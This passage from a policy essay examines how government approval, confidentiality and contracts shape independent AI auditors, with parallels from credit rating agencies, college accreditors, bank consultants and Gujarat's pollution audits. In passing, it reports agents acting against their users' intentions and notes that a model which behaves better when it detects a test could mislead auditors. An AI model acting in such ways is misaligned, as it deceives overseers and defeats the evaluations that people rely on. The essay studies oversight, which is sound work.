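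These terms protect METR's conclusions better than its evidence. If a company refused to release the transcript that convinced METR of a danger, METR could presumably still say it was worried, but readers would have to take its word for it. According to The Decoder, the report did document 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, so the companies' power over evidence didn't prevent METR from publishing a good deal of bad news.

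METR also tells its own staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI developers, according to its February 2026 description of its confidentiality policy. Staff may make specific points, such as that a company's published safety framework lacks a certain component. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to some capability. Even confirming that METR doesn't have access to something can reveal information by exclusion.

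Companies would probably share much less without such a policy, so the public may learn more on balance with it. But the policy makes an evaluator's silence hard to interpret, because a researcher who declines to comment on a model may have found a danger, found nothing or never tested it.

Giving an investigator legal power is one way to stop companies from setting the scope of an investigation. Common Dreams reports a proposal by Arnold and Llerena for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents and work with experts such as METR. They model it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. Such a body could insist on examining how OpenAI trained its agents. But whether an evaluator working for it could publish would then depend on the government's terms instead of OpenAI's.

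### How a regulator can stop publication directly

A contract is the simplest way for a government to restrict an evaluator. Under the European Commission's model contract for services, the European Union owns the results a contractor produces for it, and both sides must protect information that either identifies in writing as confidential. Individual contracts can depart from the model. An evaluator working for the European AI Office, as METR does, needs to know whether it can publish its own results, whether it must ask first, and what happens if it gets no reply. The same questions matter in a grant or partnership with Britain's AI Security Institute. Officials can prevent publication if the agreement requires their consent, but can only object if it requires 30 days' notice.

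Legislation can also require secrecy. The EU's AI Act imposes confidentiality on everyone involved in applying it, to protect interests such as trade secrets, national security and the effective implementation of the Act, particularly its inspections and audits. An official could argue that revealing a weakness in an official test would undermine those audits. The auditor could reply that the Act protects information obtained while carrying out official tasks, and that its own opinion of a test isn't such information. A cautious auditor might keep quiet rather than test that argument in court.

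An American executive order from 2009 lets officials classify information, which makes it an official secret, if disclosure could damage national security. The order covers information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. An evaluator under a government contract is therefore much more exposed to classification than one doing its own research with public tools. The order forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment to an agency, but an outsider who hasn't seen the information will struggle to prove that this was the reason.

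Supervisory secrecy covers what a regulator learns about the companies it oversees. The Federal Reserve, for example, treats its confidential reports on banks as its own property, even when a bank holds a copy, and restricts what the bank's outside auditors may do with them. This secrecy helps banks speak candidly to examiners and may prevent panic. An AI regulator with a similar rule could show an auditor its findings about a developer and stop the auditor from revealing that officials already knew about a danger. Regulators may also withhold work they commissioned from outsiders, as Britain's financial regulator did at first with the full report on the Royal Bank of Scotland's treatment of struggling businesses.

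Under pre-publication review, an author must show a text to officials before anyone else can read it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to such a review but published a book about the fall of Saigon without it. In 1980 the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over his profits because he had broken his agreement, even though the government didn't claim in court that the book contained classified information. An evaluator whose staff accept similar terms to see a secret test could therefore face penalties for publishing something harmless.

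These direct restraints can be severe, but most leave a document that the auditor, a court or a legislator can examine. The auditor may also be able to tell readers that a restriction exists, as METR did with OpenAI's redactions, but it can't do so if it has to keep the restriction itself secret.

### Influence without a ban

Officials may not need a formal power to restrict publication if an auditor wants something from them. Suppose two evaluators bid for a government contract, and officials award up to 100 points, with 60 for the quality of the proposed method. Scored fairly, an evaluator that recently criticised the regulator would get 84 and its rival 82. If an official gives the critic's method three points fewer, the rival wins. The official can defend that score as professional judgment, which is much easier than defending an order not to publish.

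Renewal can have a similar effect without anyone making an unfair decision. If an auditor's approval expires in March, its director might postpone a critical report from February to April, even if officials never intended to punish the auditor. Informal displeasure is even harder to trace. An official might call a draft "disappointing" over the phone, or stop inviting the auditor to the regulator's meetings about future tests.

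A government can also block an evaluator's early access to models, as the White House reportedly did to Britain's AI Security Institute. The evaluator then has no early results to report, so its freedom to publish matters less.

An auditor with a written right to publish may be afraid to use it when its government approval is due for renewal. A confidentiality clause may also prevent an auditor that doesn't rely on approval from publishing. Checking only the auditor's contract or only its sources of income would miss one of these problems.

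### When the official test misses a danger

Suppose a regulator tests whether a model can attack a power company's control systems. One copy of the model gets one attempt, and several models on the market have passed because they failed. An approved auditor then finds that one of these models succeeds when several copies divide up the work. The auditor wants to publish its finding, but the regulator asks it to wait 12 weeks on security grounds.

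The auditor should withhold the prompts, transcripts and exact division of labour in its report from the public, because they would help an attacker. It can still publish its conclusion that the official test misses a dangerous capability and that a pass shouldn't reassure anyone, since this doesn't explain how to carry out the attack.

Government evaluators have recommended a similar separation. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) for an international network of government AI evaluators, distinguishes three audiences. Developers may need the full details of a vulnerability to fix it. Trusted bodies, such as governments, can receive sensitive material under suitable controls. The public should get enough to understand the result without being able to misuse it. For example, an evaluator that can't release a dangerous dataset should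 explain how it built and validated the dataset.

This guidance fits this case less well because the trusted body is also responsible for the faulty test. The auditor should still give the regulator the details, but the regulator has an interest in what the public hears.

The regulator has a good argument for delaying even the conclusion. Attackers who read a short warning learn that there is a flaw to find and roughly where to look. That knowledge could be dangerous until the developers fix their models. For the same reason, security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. The auditor might also be wrong, and a delay of a few weeks would give someone else time to repeat the test.

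How much a delay helps depends on how quickly the developers act. In this illustration, attackers have a 1% chance each week of finding the method on their own, and publishing only the conclusion raises this to 3%.

| What the auditor does | Weekly chance of discovery | Time until the fix | Chance that attackers find the method first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the conclusion now | 3% | 4 weeks | 11.5% |
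| Waits, and developers work equally fast | 1% | 4 weeks | 3.9% |
| Waits, and developers work more slowly | 1% | 12 weeks | 11.4% |

If the developers work equally fast either way, waiting cuts the risk by about two-thirds. If they take 12 weeks because there is no public pressure, waiting barely reduces it. These numbers are invented, but they show why an official who asks for a delay should be able to say what the developers will do during it.

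They also leave out the people who rely on the test. A power company that knew about the weakness could strengthen its defences or postpone using the model. Other auditors could stop issuing certificates that their customers may misunderstand. If anyone can download one of the affected models, the developer can't repair every copy, so waiting for a complete fix would mean waiting forever. A short delay could still give likely targets time to prepare.

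The auditor could reasonably give the regulator and the developers the full details immediately and agree to a short delay with a fixed end date. It should also stop issuing certificates that imply a model is safe in this area. The regulator could meanwhile announce that it is revising the test and that nobody should rely on earlier passes. It wouldn't need to explain the flaw, so attackers would learn less than from the auditor's conclusion.

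If the two sides disagree about a longer delay, someone else could decide. The Financial Express article suggests an independent reviewer with security expertise for disputes over dangerous details. The public record would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and the existence of a serious disagreement. This arrangement is sensible if the reviewer is independent, but a reviewer whom the regulator appoints and can replace might be as reluctant to embarrass the regulator as the auditor is.

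Accepting the delay doesn't mean that the regulator has captured the auditor. The auditor may have found the security argument convincing, and a few weeks' silence isn't a lasting change in its work. It looks more like capture if the auditor's staff believe the danger has passed but keep waiting because the regulator will soon decide on their approval. Once the developers have fixed their models and others have confirmed the result, there is little security reason to hide the conclusion. A regulator that still objects then, or that wants to change the word "failed" but not the technical details, is probably protecting its reputation.

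## What happened in other industries where evaluators needed official approval

Governments have long decided whose bond ratings count in law, who may accredit colleges, who may review banks and who may measure factory pollution. Some evaluators in these industries displeased the authorities, and others misled them. Their experience gives a rough idea of how officials use this power and how evaluators respond.

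### Credit ratings and the regulatory licence

A credit rating agency publishes its opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Anyone may publish such an opinion. But in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began using ratings in its own rules and counted only those from agencies it recognised. For example, stockbroking firms had to hold capital against possible losses on their bonds, and could hold less if recognised agencies rated the bonds highly.

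Frank Partnoy, a law professor, argued in 1999 that credit rating agencies were selling "regulatory licenses". For example, a pension fund may be allowed to buy only bonds that a government-recognised agency has rated highly. A company that wants to sell bonds to the fund then needs a high rating, even if nobody at the fund believes it, because the rating makes the purchase legal. Partnoy used this idea to explain why the agencies stayed so profitable when, in his view, their ratings gave investors little information that they couldn't get from bond prices.

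An evaluator whose customers need its legal status more than its opinion can survive a bad reputation but not the loss of its official approval. In 2010 Congress tried to weaken this effect by telling federal agencies to stop requiring the use of credit ratings in their rules.

Official recognition didn't make credit ratings accurate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, recognised agencies gave top ratings to bundles of risky mortgages, and the banks selling the bundles paid for the ratings. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could hire a more compliant agency. The penalties came years later and never threatened an agency's survival. Scholl warns in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that licensed AI auditors could repeat this failure.

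That is a good reason to expect little from approval alone. But Congress gave the SEC formal power to register and inspect rating agencies only in 2006, when the mortgage boom was nearly over. The crisis is therefore weak evidence about how rating agencies behave when their regulator watches them closely.

### Did the government punish Standard and Poor's for a downgrade?

In August 2011 Standard and Poor's (S&P) lowered its rating of American government debt from AAA to AA+. In February 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P for giving inflated ratings to mortgage securities before the crisis. According to the NZ Herald, the department sued no other rating agency. S&P told the court that the government was retaliating for the downgrade.

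According to BuzzFeed, Harold McGraw III, the chairman of S&P's parent company, said in a court filing that Treasury Secretary Tim Geithner had told him after the downgrade that S&P's behaviour would be "looked at very carefully". Geithner denied threatening the company.

The timing partly supports the government. Attorney General Eric Holder said the department's investigation began in November 2009, almost two years before the downgrade, so the downgrade can't have prompted it. But the downgrade could still have affected the later decision to sue, or the choice to sue S&P rather than its competitors.

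S&P settled the case in February 2015, before any verdict, agreeing to pay $1.375 billion, half to the federal government and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. According to the Justice Department, S&P also agreed to withdraw its claim of retaliation and acknowledged that the government's "voluminous" disclosures did not support the claim.

The withdrawal proves little by itself. S&P was paying more than a year's profit to end the lawsuit, and a company in that position would probably drop even a true claim. The acknowledgement is better evidence, because S&P's lawyers had looked for proof and had a strong incentive to find it. WFDD reports that Holder told reporters the search had covered 290 million documents. However, the acknowledgement was part of the same deal, and S&P said only that it had found no evidence so far.

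A later settlement made selective punishment look less likely. In January 2017, Moody's, which had kept the United States at its top rating in 2011, paid the Justice Department and a group of states almost $864 million to settle similar claims about its mortgage ratings.

S&P executives admitted that when they decided how to test and introduce updates to one rating model, they considered how the updates would affect business with the companies whose securities S&P rated. The settlement contains no finding that S&P broke the law, according to Fortune. The alleged retaliation by the government, unlike the customer influence that S&P admitted, remains unproven.

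S&P didn't restore the AAA rating, but in June 2013, four months after the government sued, it raised its outlook on American debt from negative to stable, meaning that it considered another downgrade less likely. The change could be read as an attempt to please the government, but the federal deficit was also shrinking quickly at the time.

Fitch downgraded the United States in 2023 and Moody's did so in 2025. All three of the largest agencies have now downgraded the government while relying on its recognition, which counts against the idea that approval reliably keeps evaluators from criticizing the government. The downgrades are weaker evidence that evaluators will criticize the body that approves them, because a rating of American debt is a judgment on Congress and the Treasury rather than on the SEC.

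### The agency that lost its recognition

Egan-Jones, a small rating agency in Pennsylvania, also downgraded the United States, first in July 2011 and again in early April 2012. Less than three weeks after the second downgrade, the SEC charged the firm and its founder, Sean Egan, with misleading the commission.

The charges concerned a July 2008 application in which Egan-Jones asked the SEC to recognise its ratings of governments and asset-backed securities (bonds backed by pools of loans, such as mortgages). The firm claimed that it had issued such ratings since 1995 and had current ratings of 150 issuers of asset-backed securities and 50 governments. The SEC's *Egan-Jones and Founder Sean Egan Agree to 18-Month Bars* (2013) states that the firm had not made any such ratings readily available to the public before applying. The SEC also found that Egan-Jones had broken rules on record-keeping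 and conflicts of interest. For example, two analysts owned securities of issuers they helped to rate.

In January 2013 Egan-Jones accepted the loss of its recognition in both categories without admitting or denying the findings. It could reapply after 18 months. No agency had lost recognised status before, according to *Egan-Jones becomes first rating agency to be barred by SEC*.

The stated grounds are much easier to check than a complaint about an auditor's objectivity, because they concern whether the firm had 150 published ratings. The charges came about three weeks after the April downgrade, which looks bad, but regulators rarely build such a case that quickly, and the application was nearly four years old by then. No public evidence connects the two events. Egan-Jones sued the SEC in June 2012, claiming that it couldn't get a fair hearing in the SEC's own proceedings (SEC Actions,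 *Ratings Company, Founder Settle with SEC*), but the settlement left that question open.

A regulator can also bring a true charge against a critic while ignoring the same conduct elsewhere. In January 2015 S&P, a larger firm, agreed to stop rating a common type of commercial mortgage security for a year after the SEC accused it of misleading investors about its methods. So the SEC didn't restrict only small agencies, but S&P had also downgraded the United States, so its case doesn't show whether the SEC was equally strict with agencies that hadn't.

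Even with the SEC's case against it pending, Egan-Jones cut its rating of the United States again in September 2012, from AA to AA−. The bar later took away the firm's regulatory licence to rate governments. In the Associated Press' *SEC settles with Egan-Jones over gov't ratings* (2013), Bill Hassiepen of Egan-Jones explained that the firm could still issue government ratings, but "as far as the SEC is concerned they wouldn't exist".

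Egan-Jones was also risking only a small part of its business, since it kept its recognition for rating companies, which Hassiepen called its "bread and butter". Its boldness fits the earlier calculation that an evaluator speaks more freely when little of its income depends on approval, but one firm with an outspoken founder isn't enough to confirm that calculation.

### College accreditors and the Department of Education

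American students can generally use federal grants and loans only at colleges approved by an accreditor that the Department of Education recognises. Accreditors are private nonprofit organisations funded by fees from the colleges they assess. They control access to more than $100 billion a year in student aid, according to the White House's *Reforming Accreditation To Strengthen Higher Education* (2025). An accreditor without recognition could still inspect colleges, but most of its colleges would have to switch to a recognised one or lose their students' federal aid.

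Antoinette Flores of the Council for Higher Education Accreditation, an association that promotes accreditation, told NPR that Congress wanted accreditors to set their own standards (Turner, *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges*). But in a 2023 campaign video, Donald Trump called accreditation his "secret weapon" for reclaiming universities from "the radical left".

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the education secretary to hold accreditors accountable for poor performance or for violating civil rights law, with penalties that could include suspending or ending their recognition. The government argued that accreditors had failed students and taxpayers, and that colleges should be free from unlawful discrimination. In its guide *What the Executive Order on Accreditation Means for Your Campus*, the American Association of University Professors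 objected that the administration was misusing civil rights law to undermine accreditors' independence.

Federal officials found that Columbia University had violated Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Education Secretary Linda McMahon accused Columbia's leaders of "deliberate indifference" to the harassment of Jewish students after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Tucker reported for CNN. Her department then took the matter to the university's accreditor, the Middle States Commission on Higher Education.

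| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6–9 April 2025 | Middle States visits Columbia for a periodic evaluation |
| 23 April | President Trump signs the order on accreditation |
| 16 May | Middle States asks Columbia for more information on four standards, including ethics and integrity |
| 22 May | Federal officials notify Columbia that it has violated Title VI |
| 4 June | The Department of Education notifies Middle States |
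| 10 June | Middle States asks for more information, this time only on ethics and integrity |
| 26 June | Middle States warns Columbia that its accreditation may be in jeopardy |
| 12 March 2026 | Middle States reaffirms Columbia's accreditation |

The warning came 22 days after the department's notice. In it, the accreditor asked Columbia to report on any agreements with the government that followed from the civil rights investigations, so the government's findings affected what the accreditor asked for. But a finding of discrimination is relevant to a standard on ethics and integrity, and an accreditor that ignored it would be doing a poor job. The Education Department also had a legal argument for contacting accreditors. When it used the same approach with Harvard's accreditor, it cited a regulation that requires accreditors to act when a member fails to meet their standards.

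Middle States had already asked about ethics and integrity on 16 May, before the notice, which suggests it had doubts of its own. But the president had threatened accreditors' recognition three weeks earlier, so the timing doesn't show what Middle States would have done without political pressure.

The outcome is hard to interpret too. Columbia remained accredited throughout, but removal would have been unusual. Middle States withdrew accreditation from only seven institutions between 1995 and 2024, according to Ithaka S+R's *Understanding the Federal Role in Higher Education Accreditation*. Columbia also reached a $200 million settlement with the Trump administration. Adam Kissel, a higher education expert quoted in The College Fix's *Columbia U. unlikely to lose accreditation despite ‘warning,’ expert says*, thought the settlement had probably addressed the civil rights concerns. Middle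 States reaffirmed the accreditation after sending a team to the campus in January 2026. Middle States may have found real improvement, or the government may have stopped pressing.

Nobody has produced evidence that the warning was inaccurate or that Middle States issued it out of fear, and both would be needed to show that the regulator had captured the accreditor. If such evidence did emerge, it would show an evaluator becoming too harsh on the institution it assessed, rather than too lenient.

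### New rules for accreditors in 2026

The government's influence over accreditors has since grown. On 21 October 2026 the department barred two accreditors of vocational schools from accepting new institutions for 12 months. According to Duane Morris' *Department Of Education Tightens Oversight Of Three Large Accrediting Agencies* (2026), the department found that one had failed 21 of its criteria and the other had failed 17. One must keep about 300 applications on hold. Both must certify their compliance every month, and the department can immediately end its recognition of an accreditor that misses a single certification.

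These restrictions may be deserved, and nothing suggests that either accreditor had criticised the department. But they show that an approving body can do a lot to an evaluator without formally withdrawing its approval. A ban on taking new clients might hurt an evaluator more than a fine would.

Nine days later the department published a broader rule, which takes effect in July 2027. Accreditors will have to examine colleges' policies on academic freedom and "intellectual diversity", meaning whether students encounter a range of viewpoints. Robert Shireman, a former Obama administration education official, told NPR that the government could now tell colleges, through their accreditors, what balance of opinions to have. International Business Times UK's *Trump's 'Secret Weapon' Against Colleges Goes Live in July* reports that department spokeswoman Ellen Keast answered that the rule gives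 the department no authority "to police speech" and requires no specific policies.

Not all supporters of free speech oppose the rule. In *The good, the bad, and the vague*, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a civil liberties group, calls the rule better in some ways and worse in others. FIRE had reported several colleges to their accreditors for breaking the accreditors' free expression standards, and says the accreditors usually rejected or ignored its complaints. If that is right, some outside pressure could make accreditors apply their standards more faithfully.

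The rule has already affected what accreditors do. *Columbia's accreditor to review standards after Department of Education finalizes accreditation rule* (Cherukuri, 2026) reports that Middle States announced a week after the rule's publication that it would review its standards. Adapting to a published rule is ordinary compliance, but the rule's vagueness creates a bigger risk. Flores said that some accreditors are "kind of guessing in the dark" about what the department expects, and an accreditor that has to guess has good reason to do more than the rule requires.

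Two weeks before the department finalised the rule, another accreditor, the Commission on Colleges and Universities, was planning to assess intellectual diversity (Quinn, 2026, *AAUP Opposes Accreditor's Intellectual Diversity Proposal*). The department says the rule doesn't require accreditors to create a separate standard on the subject. The commission's draft standard alone doesn't show whether it was anticipating the government's wishes or sincerely thinks that colleges need more debate.

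The rule also makes it easier to found an accreditor. A new one no longer needs two years' experience making accreditation decisions before it seeks recognition, according to Duane Morris' *Competition, Quality And Control* (2026). Colleges could benefit, because they could leave an accreditor that treated them badly. But the department will also depend less on any one accreditor, so an established accreditor that criticises the department will have less protection. The law firm adds that Congress didn't ask for the rule and that parts of it may exceed the department's legal authority, so a court may strike some of it down.

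### Two reviews by the same bank consultant

Banks accused of wrongdoing often hire consultants to examine their past conduct and report to regulators. Promontory Financial Group is one of the best-known firms that do this work. It got into trouble for saying too little in a review for a client in New York, and a British regulator refused to publish another of its reviews in full.

In the New York case, Promontory had examined payments by Standard Chartered, a British bank suspected of handling transactions for Iranian clients in breach of American sanctions. New York's Department of Financial Services published an investigation of that work in August 2015. The department concluded that Promontory had softened its reports in the bank's favour, sometimes at the request of the bank or its lawyers and sometimes on its own initiative. The investigators had obtained emails and earlier wording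 of the reports, so they could see what had changed and often why.

The department controlled who could see confidential information about the banks it supervised. It didn't license consultants, but a consultant without access to that information could do little regulatory work for those banks. The department announced that it would stop giving Promontory access. Promontory at first promised to fight the decision in court. About two weeks later, it agreed to pay $15 million and take on no new work of this kind for six months, and accepted that some of its conduct had fallen short of the department's requirements.

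Here the regulator used its power to make reports more accurate. The department had already imposed similar suspensions on the consulting arms of Deloitte in 2013 and PwC in 2014. Other consultants surely noticed, although nobody seems to have measured whether their reports became more candid. The penalty came about five years after Promontory had done most of the work, but Promontory gave in within weeks once the department acted. A firm would probably have found it just as hard to hold out if the department had punished it for a less legitimate reason.

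The British case concerned a unit of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) that dealt with struggling business customers. After allegations that the unit had damaged viable companies for profit, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned a review from Promontory's British arm, which worked with the accounting firm Mazars. British law lets the FCA order such a review and make the bank pay for it. The reviewers finished in September 2016 and reported widespread mistreatment of customers.

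The FCA published a short summary that November and a longer one in October 2017, but refused to release the full report. It argued that the law stopped it from disclosing confidential information without the bank's consent. This was a serious argument, because such disclosure is a criminal offence in Britain. In February 2018 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published the full report, relying on Parliament's protection from legal action.

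There is no sign that the FCA made Promontory change its conclusions. The reviewers criticised the bank that was paying them, and the FCA included much of that criticism in its summaries. But the reviewers had no power to publish the report, and for 17 months after they finished, business owners who wanted to know what it said about their treatment had to rely on the FCA's summaries or on leaks. The FCA also wasn't the report's main target, so its refusal to publish is better evidence that a regulator can control publication than that it hides its own mistakes.

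Promontory softened its reports when the bank was in charge and wrote a tough one when the regulator was. Who was in charge may not explain the difference, because different people did the two reviews in different countries, and the British team finished a year after the New York settlement, when the whole firm had reason to be careful. An experiment in India gives much better evidence on whether changing who controls an evaluator changes what it reports.

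### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the results to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The factory chose and paid its own auditor.

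The auditors already needed official approval from the board, which recertified audit teams every two years and could withdraw certification for inaccurate reports. Auditors still sold reports for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), less than it cost to take the measurements. The board considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 factories subject to this type of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of them (233) for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

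- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, compared with the average of about 24,000 that factories in the other group reported paying.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning the factory, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
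- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The cheating was clearest in the results for dust particles in chimney gases, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. An auditor who wanted to protect a client without attracting attention would report a figure slightly below the limit.

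| Share of dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the dust limit, but back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some auditors apparently still cheated, given the 39% in the table.

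Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. The dirtiest factories improved most. Honest reports put them at the greatest risk, because the board reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit.

This is the strongest evidence in any of the four industries that outside control can make evaluators more honest. Factories were randomly assigned to the new system, so the difference is unlikely to come from cleaner factories volunteering for it. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the result. The researchers also knew roughly the true pollution levels, whereas nobody knows what Middle States would have concluded about Columbia without government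 pressure.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that the changes support one another, because randomly assigned auditors still need enough pay to take measurements, and higher pay would achieve little if nobody checked the readings. They also found signs that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, though not from a randomised comparison.

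Gujarat's experience also doesn't show that regulators should have full discretion over auditors. Under the old system, the board could already withdraw an auditor's certification, and auditors misled it anyway. The experiment assigned auditors at random, set their bonuses by formula, and had their readings checked by colleges that never audited these factories. The board supported these measures, but an official couldn't use them to deny a disliked auditor the next job.

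The experiment also doesn't test whether auditors will criticise a regulator. The board wanted accurate readings, so an honest auditor pleased it. The audits measured pollution against fixed limits, and the reports advised the factory. Neither assessed whether a limit was too lax or whether the board punished violators. The factories, not the auditors, raised the second issue when they asked the state's High Court to abolish the audits because the board wasn't following up on them. The court refused. An auditor who depended on the board for certification might have agreed with the factories without saying so, and would still have been rated accurate in the back-checks.

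### What transfers to AI

Government approval of an AI auditor will work like a regulatory licence only if the auditor's clients get some legal benefit from it. SB 813 gives them little, so an auditor that lost its designation in California could keep publishing the same opinions without the official status, roughly as Egan-Jones could after 2013. The FRONTIER Act would create a much stronger licence by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed auditor.

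AI auditors may also be less able to withstand government action than the rating agencies were. S&P could afford to fight the government for two years and then pay $1.375 billion. Egan-Jones was small, but it kept the recognition that mattered most to its business. A young company that sells only one kind of AI audit would have neither S&P's money nor another recognition to rely on.

Back-checks would be easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. Retesting would expose an auditor that invented or misreported results. It would be much less useful against one that chose an easy test, because the second team would run the same test and get the same answer. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could also mislead both teams. AI auditors often have to judge whether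 a safeguard is good enough, without the agreed units and legal limits that pollution auditors had.

The small number of AI developers would also make an auditor's accuracy harder to measure. In Gujarat, researchers could estimate it from many readings at several factories, but an AI auditor might examine only two or three leading developers a year. One disagreement with a second team wouldn't show whether the auditor was dishonest, careless or unlucky, so a bonus for accuracy could reward luck. Officials would also have to rely more on their own judgment of the auditor, which the auditor might find harder to contest than a formula.

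Governments may nevertheless take a large part in AI audits. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in the United States and found that public bodies did more of the work themselves where failures could badly harm outsiders, claims were expensive to verify and the evidence was sensitive, as in aviation. Advanced AI fits that description well. They recommend that public bodies participate directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, particularly those that need access to a model's inner workings, and oversee a private market for other audits. They didn't measure whether public involvement made audits more effective. If governments follow this advice, private auditors will more often assess models that their approving body has also tested, and an honest report may contradict the official one.

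Accreditation is probably the closest political parallel, because the approving body has strong views about the institutions that evaluators assess. A government in dispute with an AI developer could ask the developer's auditor to reassess it, as the Department of Education did with Columbia's accreditor, and the request might be justified. An AI auditor could respond with test results that others can reproduce, which are harder to produce for a standard on ethics and integrity. But under a criterion as broad as SB 813's clause on an auditor's conduct, it would have to guess what officials want, much as accreditors do now.

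None of these industries offers a clear test of whether evaluators will criticise the standards of the body that approves them. The dispute over accreditation comes closest. Flores and Shireman criticised the department's new rule, but neither runs an accreditor that needs the department's recognition. Accreditors might be keeping quiet out of fear, or they might be leaving the argument to others while they work out how to comply.

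## What evaluators can do: refusing exclusive arrangements and spreading dependence

An evaluator has little say over officials' discretion, but it can limit how much it would lose by displeasing them. It can start by checking its contracts for clauses that would require it to give up its other clients, its methods or its right to publish.

### Three kinds of exclusivity

An exclusive arrangement can tie an evaluator to one regulator, make the evaluator the only one that regulator uses, or give the regulator sole rights to the evaluator's findings or methods. A contract can do any of these without using the word "exclusive". The clauses below are invented examples.

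| Kind of exclusivity | Example of a clause | How it makes the evaluator more dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Working for only one regulator | "The contractor will not do similar work for another public body during this contract or for two years afterwards." | No other regulator can replace the lost income |
| Being a regulator's only evaluator | "The authority will obtain all its cyber evaluations from the contractor." | One contract can grow into most of the evaluator's income |
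| Giving a regulator sole rights | "All results and tools belong to the authority. The contractor may not use them without written consent." | The evaluator can't publish the results or use the tools to win other work |

A regulator may have a good reason to want an evaluator to itself, because an evaluator that has seen its secret tests could reveal them to another government, even by accident. But a narrower clause would usually prevent such leaks, for example by keeping the staff who saw the tests off similar projects for six months. Minimum commitments can also tie an evaluator to one regulator. If a contract reserves 80% of a 20-person team's time, the evaluator has the equivalent of four people left to serve everyone else.

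Being a regulator's only evaluator has a more ambiguous effect, because the regulator then depends on the evaluator too. How much this protects the evaluator depends on how quickly officials could replace it. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records that in July 2025 the British government gave a single contractor, Rethink Priorities UK, a £5 million research and evaluation contract for its AI Security Institute. The contract was worth twice the original estimate and attracted 18 bids. The institute isn't a regulator and also works with METR, so Rethink Priorities isn't its only evaluator. But a regulator's sole evaluator would have little protection if it had 17 rivals for the job. Outsiders also might not notice if it became more timid, because they would have no other official evaluator's reports to compare with its own.

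The European AI Office's contracts raise the question of exclusive rights. The office wants outside contractors to help it assess the risks of general-purpose models and monitor compliance, according to a copy of the tender notice (lrvalstybe.lt, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The €9.08 million tender had six parts, five of them on particular risks (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). Another copy of the notice lists developing evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission" among the tasks (AuftragSelect, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, announced that it would lead the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*).

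A regulator can keep test questions secret without owning the method for writing them. A contract could reserve one set of questions for the Commission and let the evaluator use the same method to write new ones for other clients. The phrase "private to the Commission" could mean that only the questions are reserved, or that the method is too. METR has favoured sharing its methods. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR sought people to help governments and other auditors run tests it had designed.

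### Refusing exclusivity without refusing approval

An evaluator can turn down all of these clauses and still apply for approval. Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires an auditor to work only under California's scheme. But an auditor that refused approval altogether would have to give up every covered audit in California from 2029, and the public would lose a useful check on its competence.

An auditor that avoids exclusive contracts still depends on the government if all its clients need it to hold the same government licence. It also needs some work that requires no licence, such as research evaluations or advice to insurers.

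No AI evaluator is known to have publicly refused an exclusive role with a regulator. Perhaps no regulator has offered one, or evaluators have refused privately. The closest example is FAR.AI, which states in *We are committed to transparency* that it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. It doesn't name the clients, who may all have been companies rather than regulators.

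FAR.AI accepts confidentiality agreements and sometimes assigns intellectual property to its clients, but it promises never to sign an agreement that would jeopardise its freedom to comment on publicly available models. An auditor could make a similar promise about official standards and refuse any contract that would stop it from criticising a test the regulator had published.

### Do evaluators' own rules cover governments?

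Evaluators seem to have written most of their conflict-of-interest rules with AI companies in mind. METR refuses company money and, according to its *Why donate?*, also refuses donations that employees of leading AI companies make or direct. MINT Lab reports that AVERI refuses cash from these companies and their executives but accepts credits for using models from six technology companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The Decoder reports that AVERI's funding includes donations from AI company employees. FAR.AI caps its revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total.

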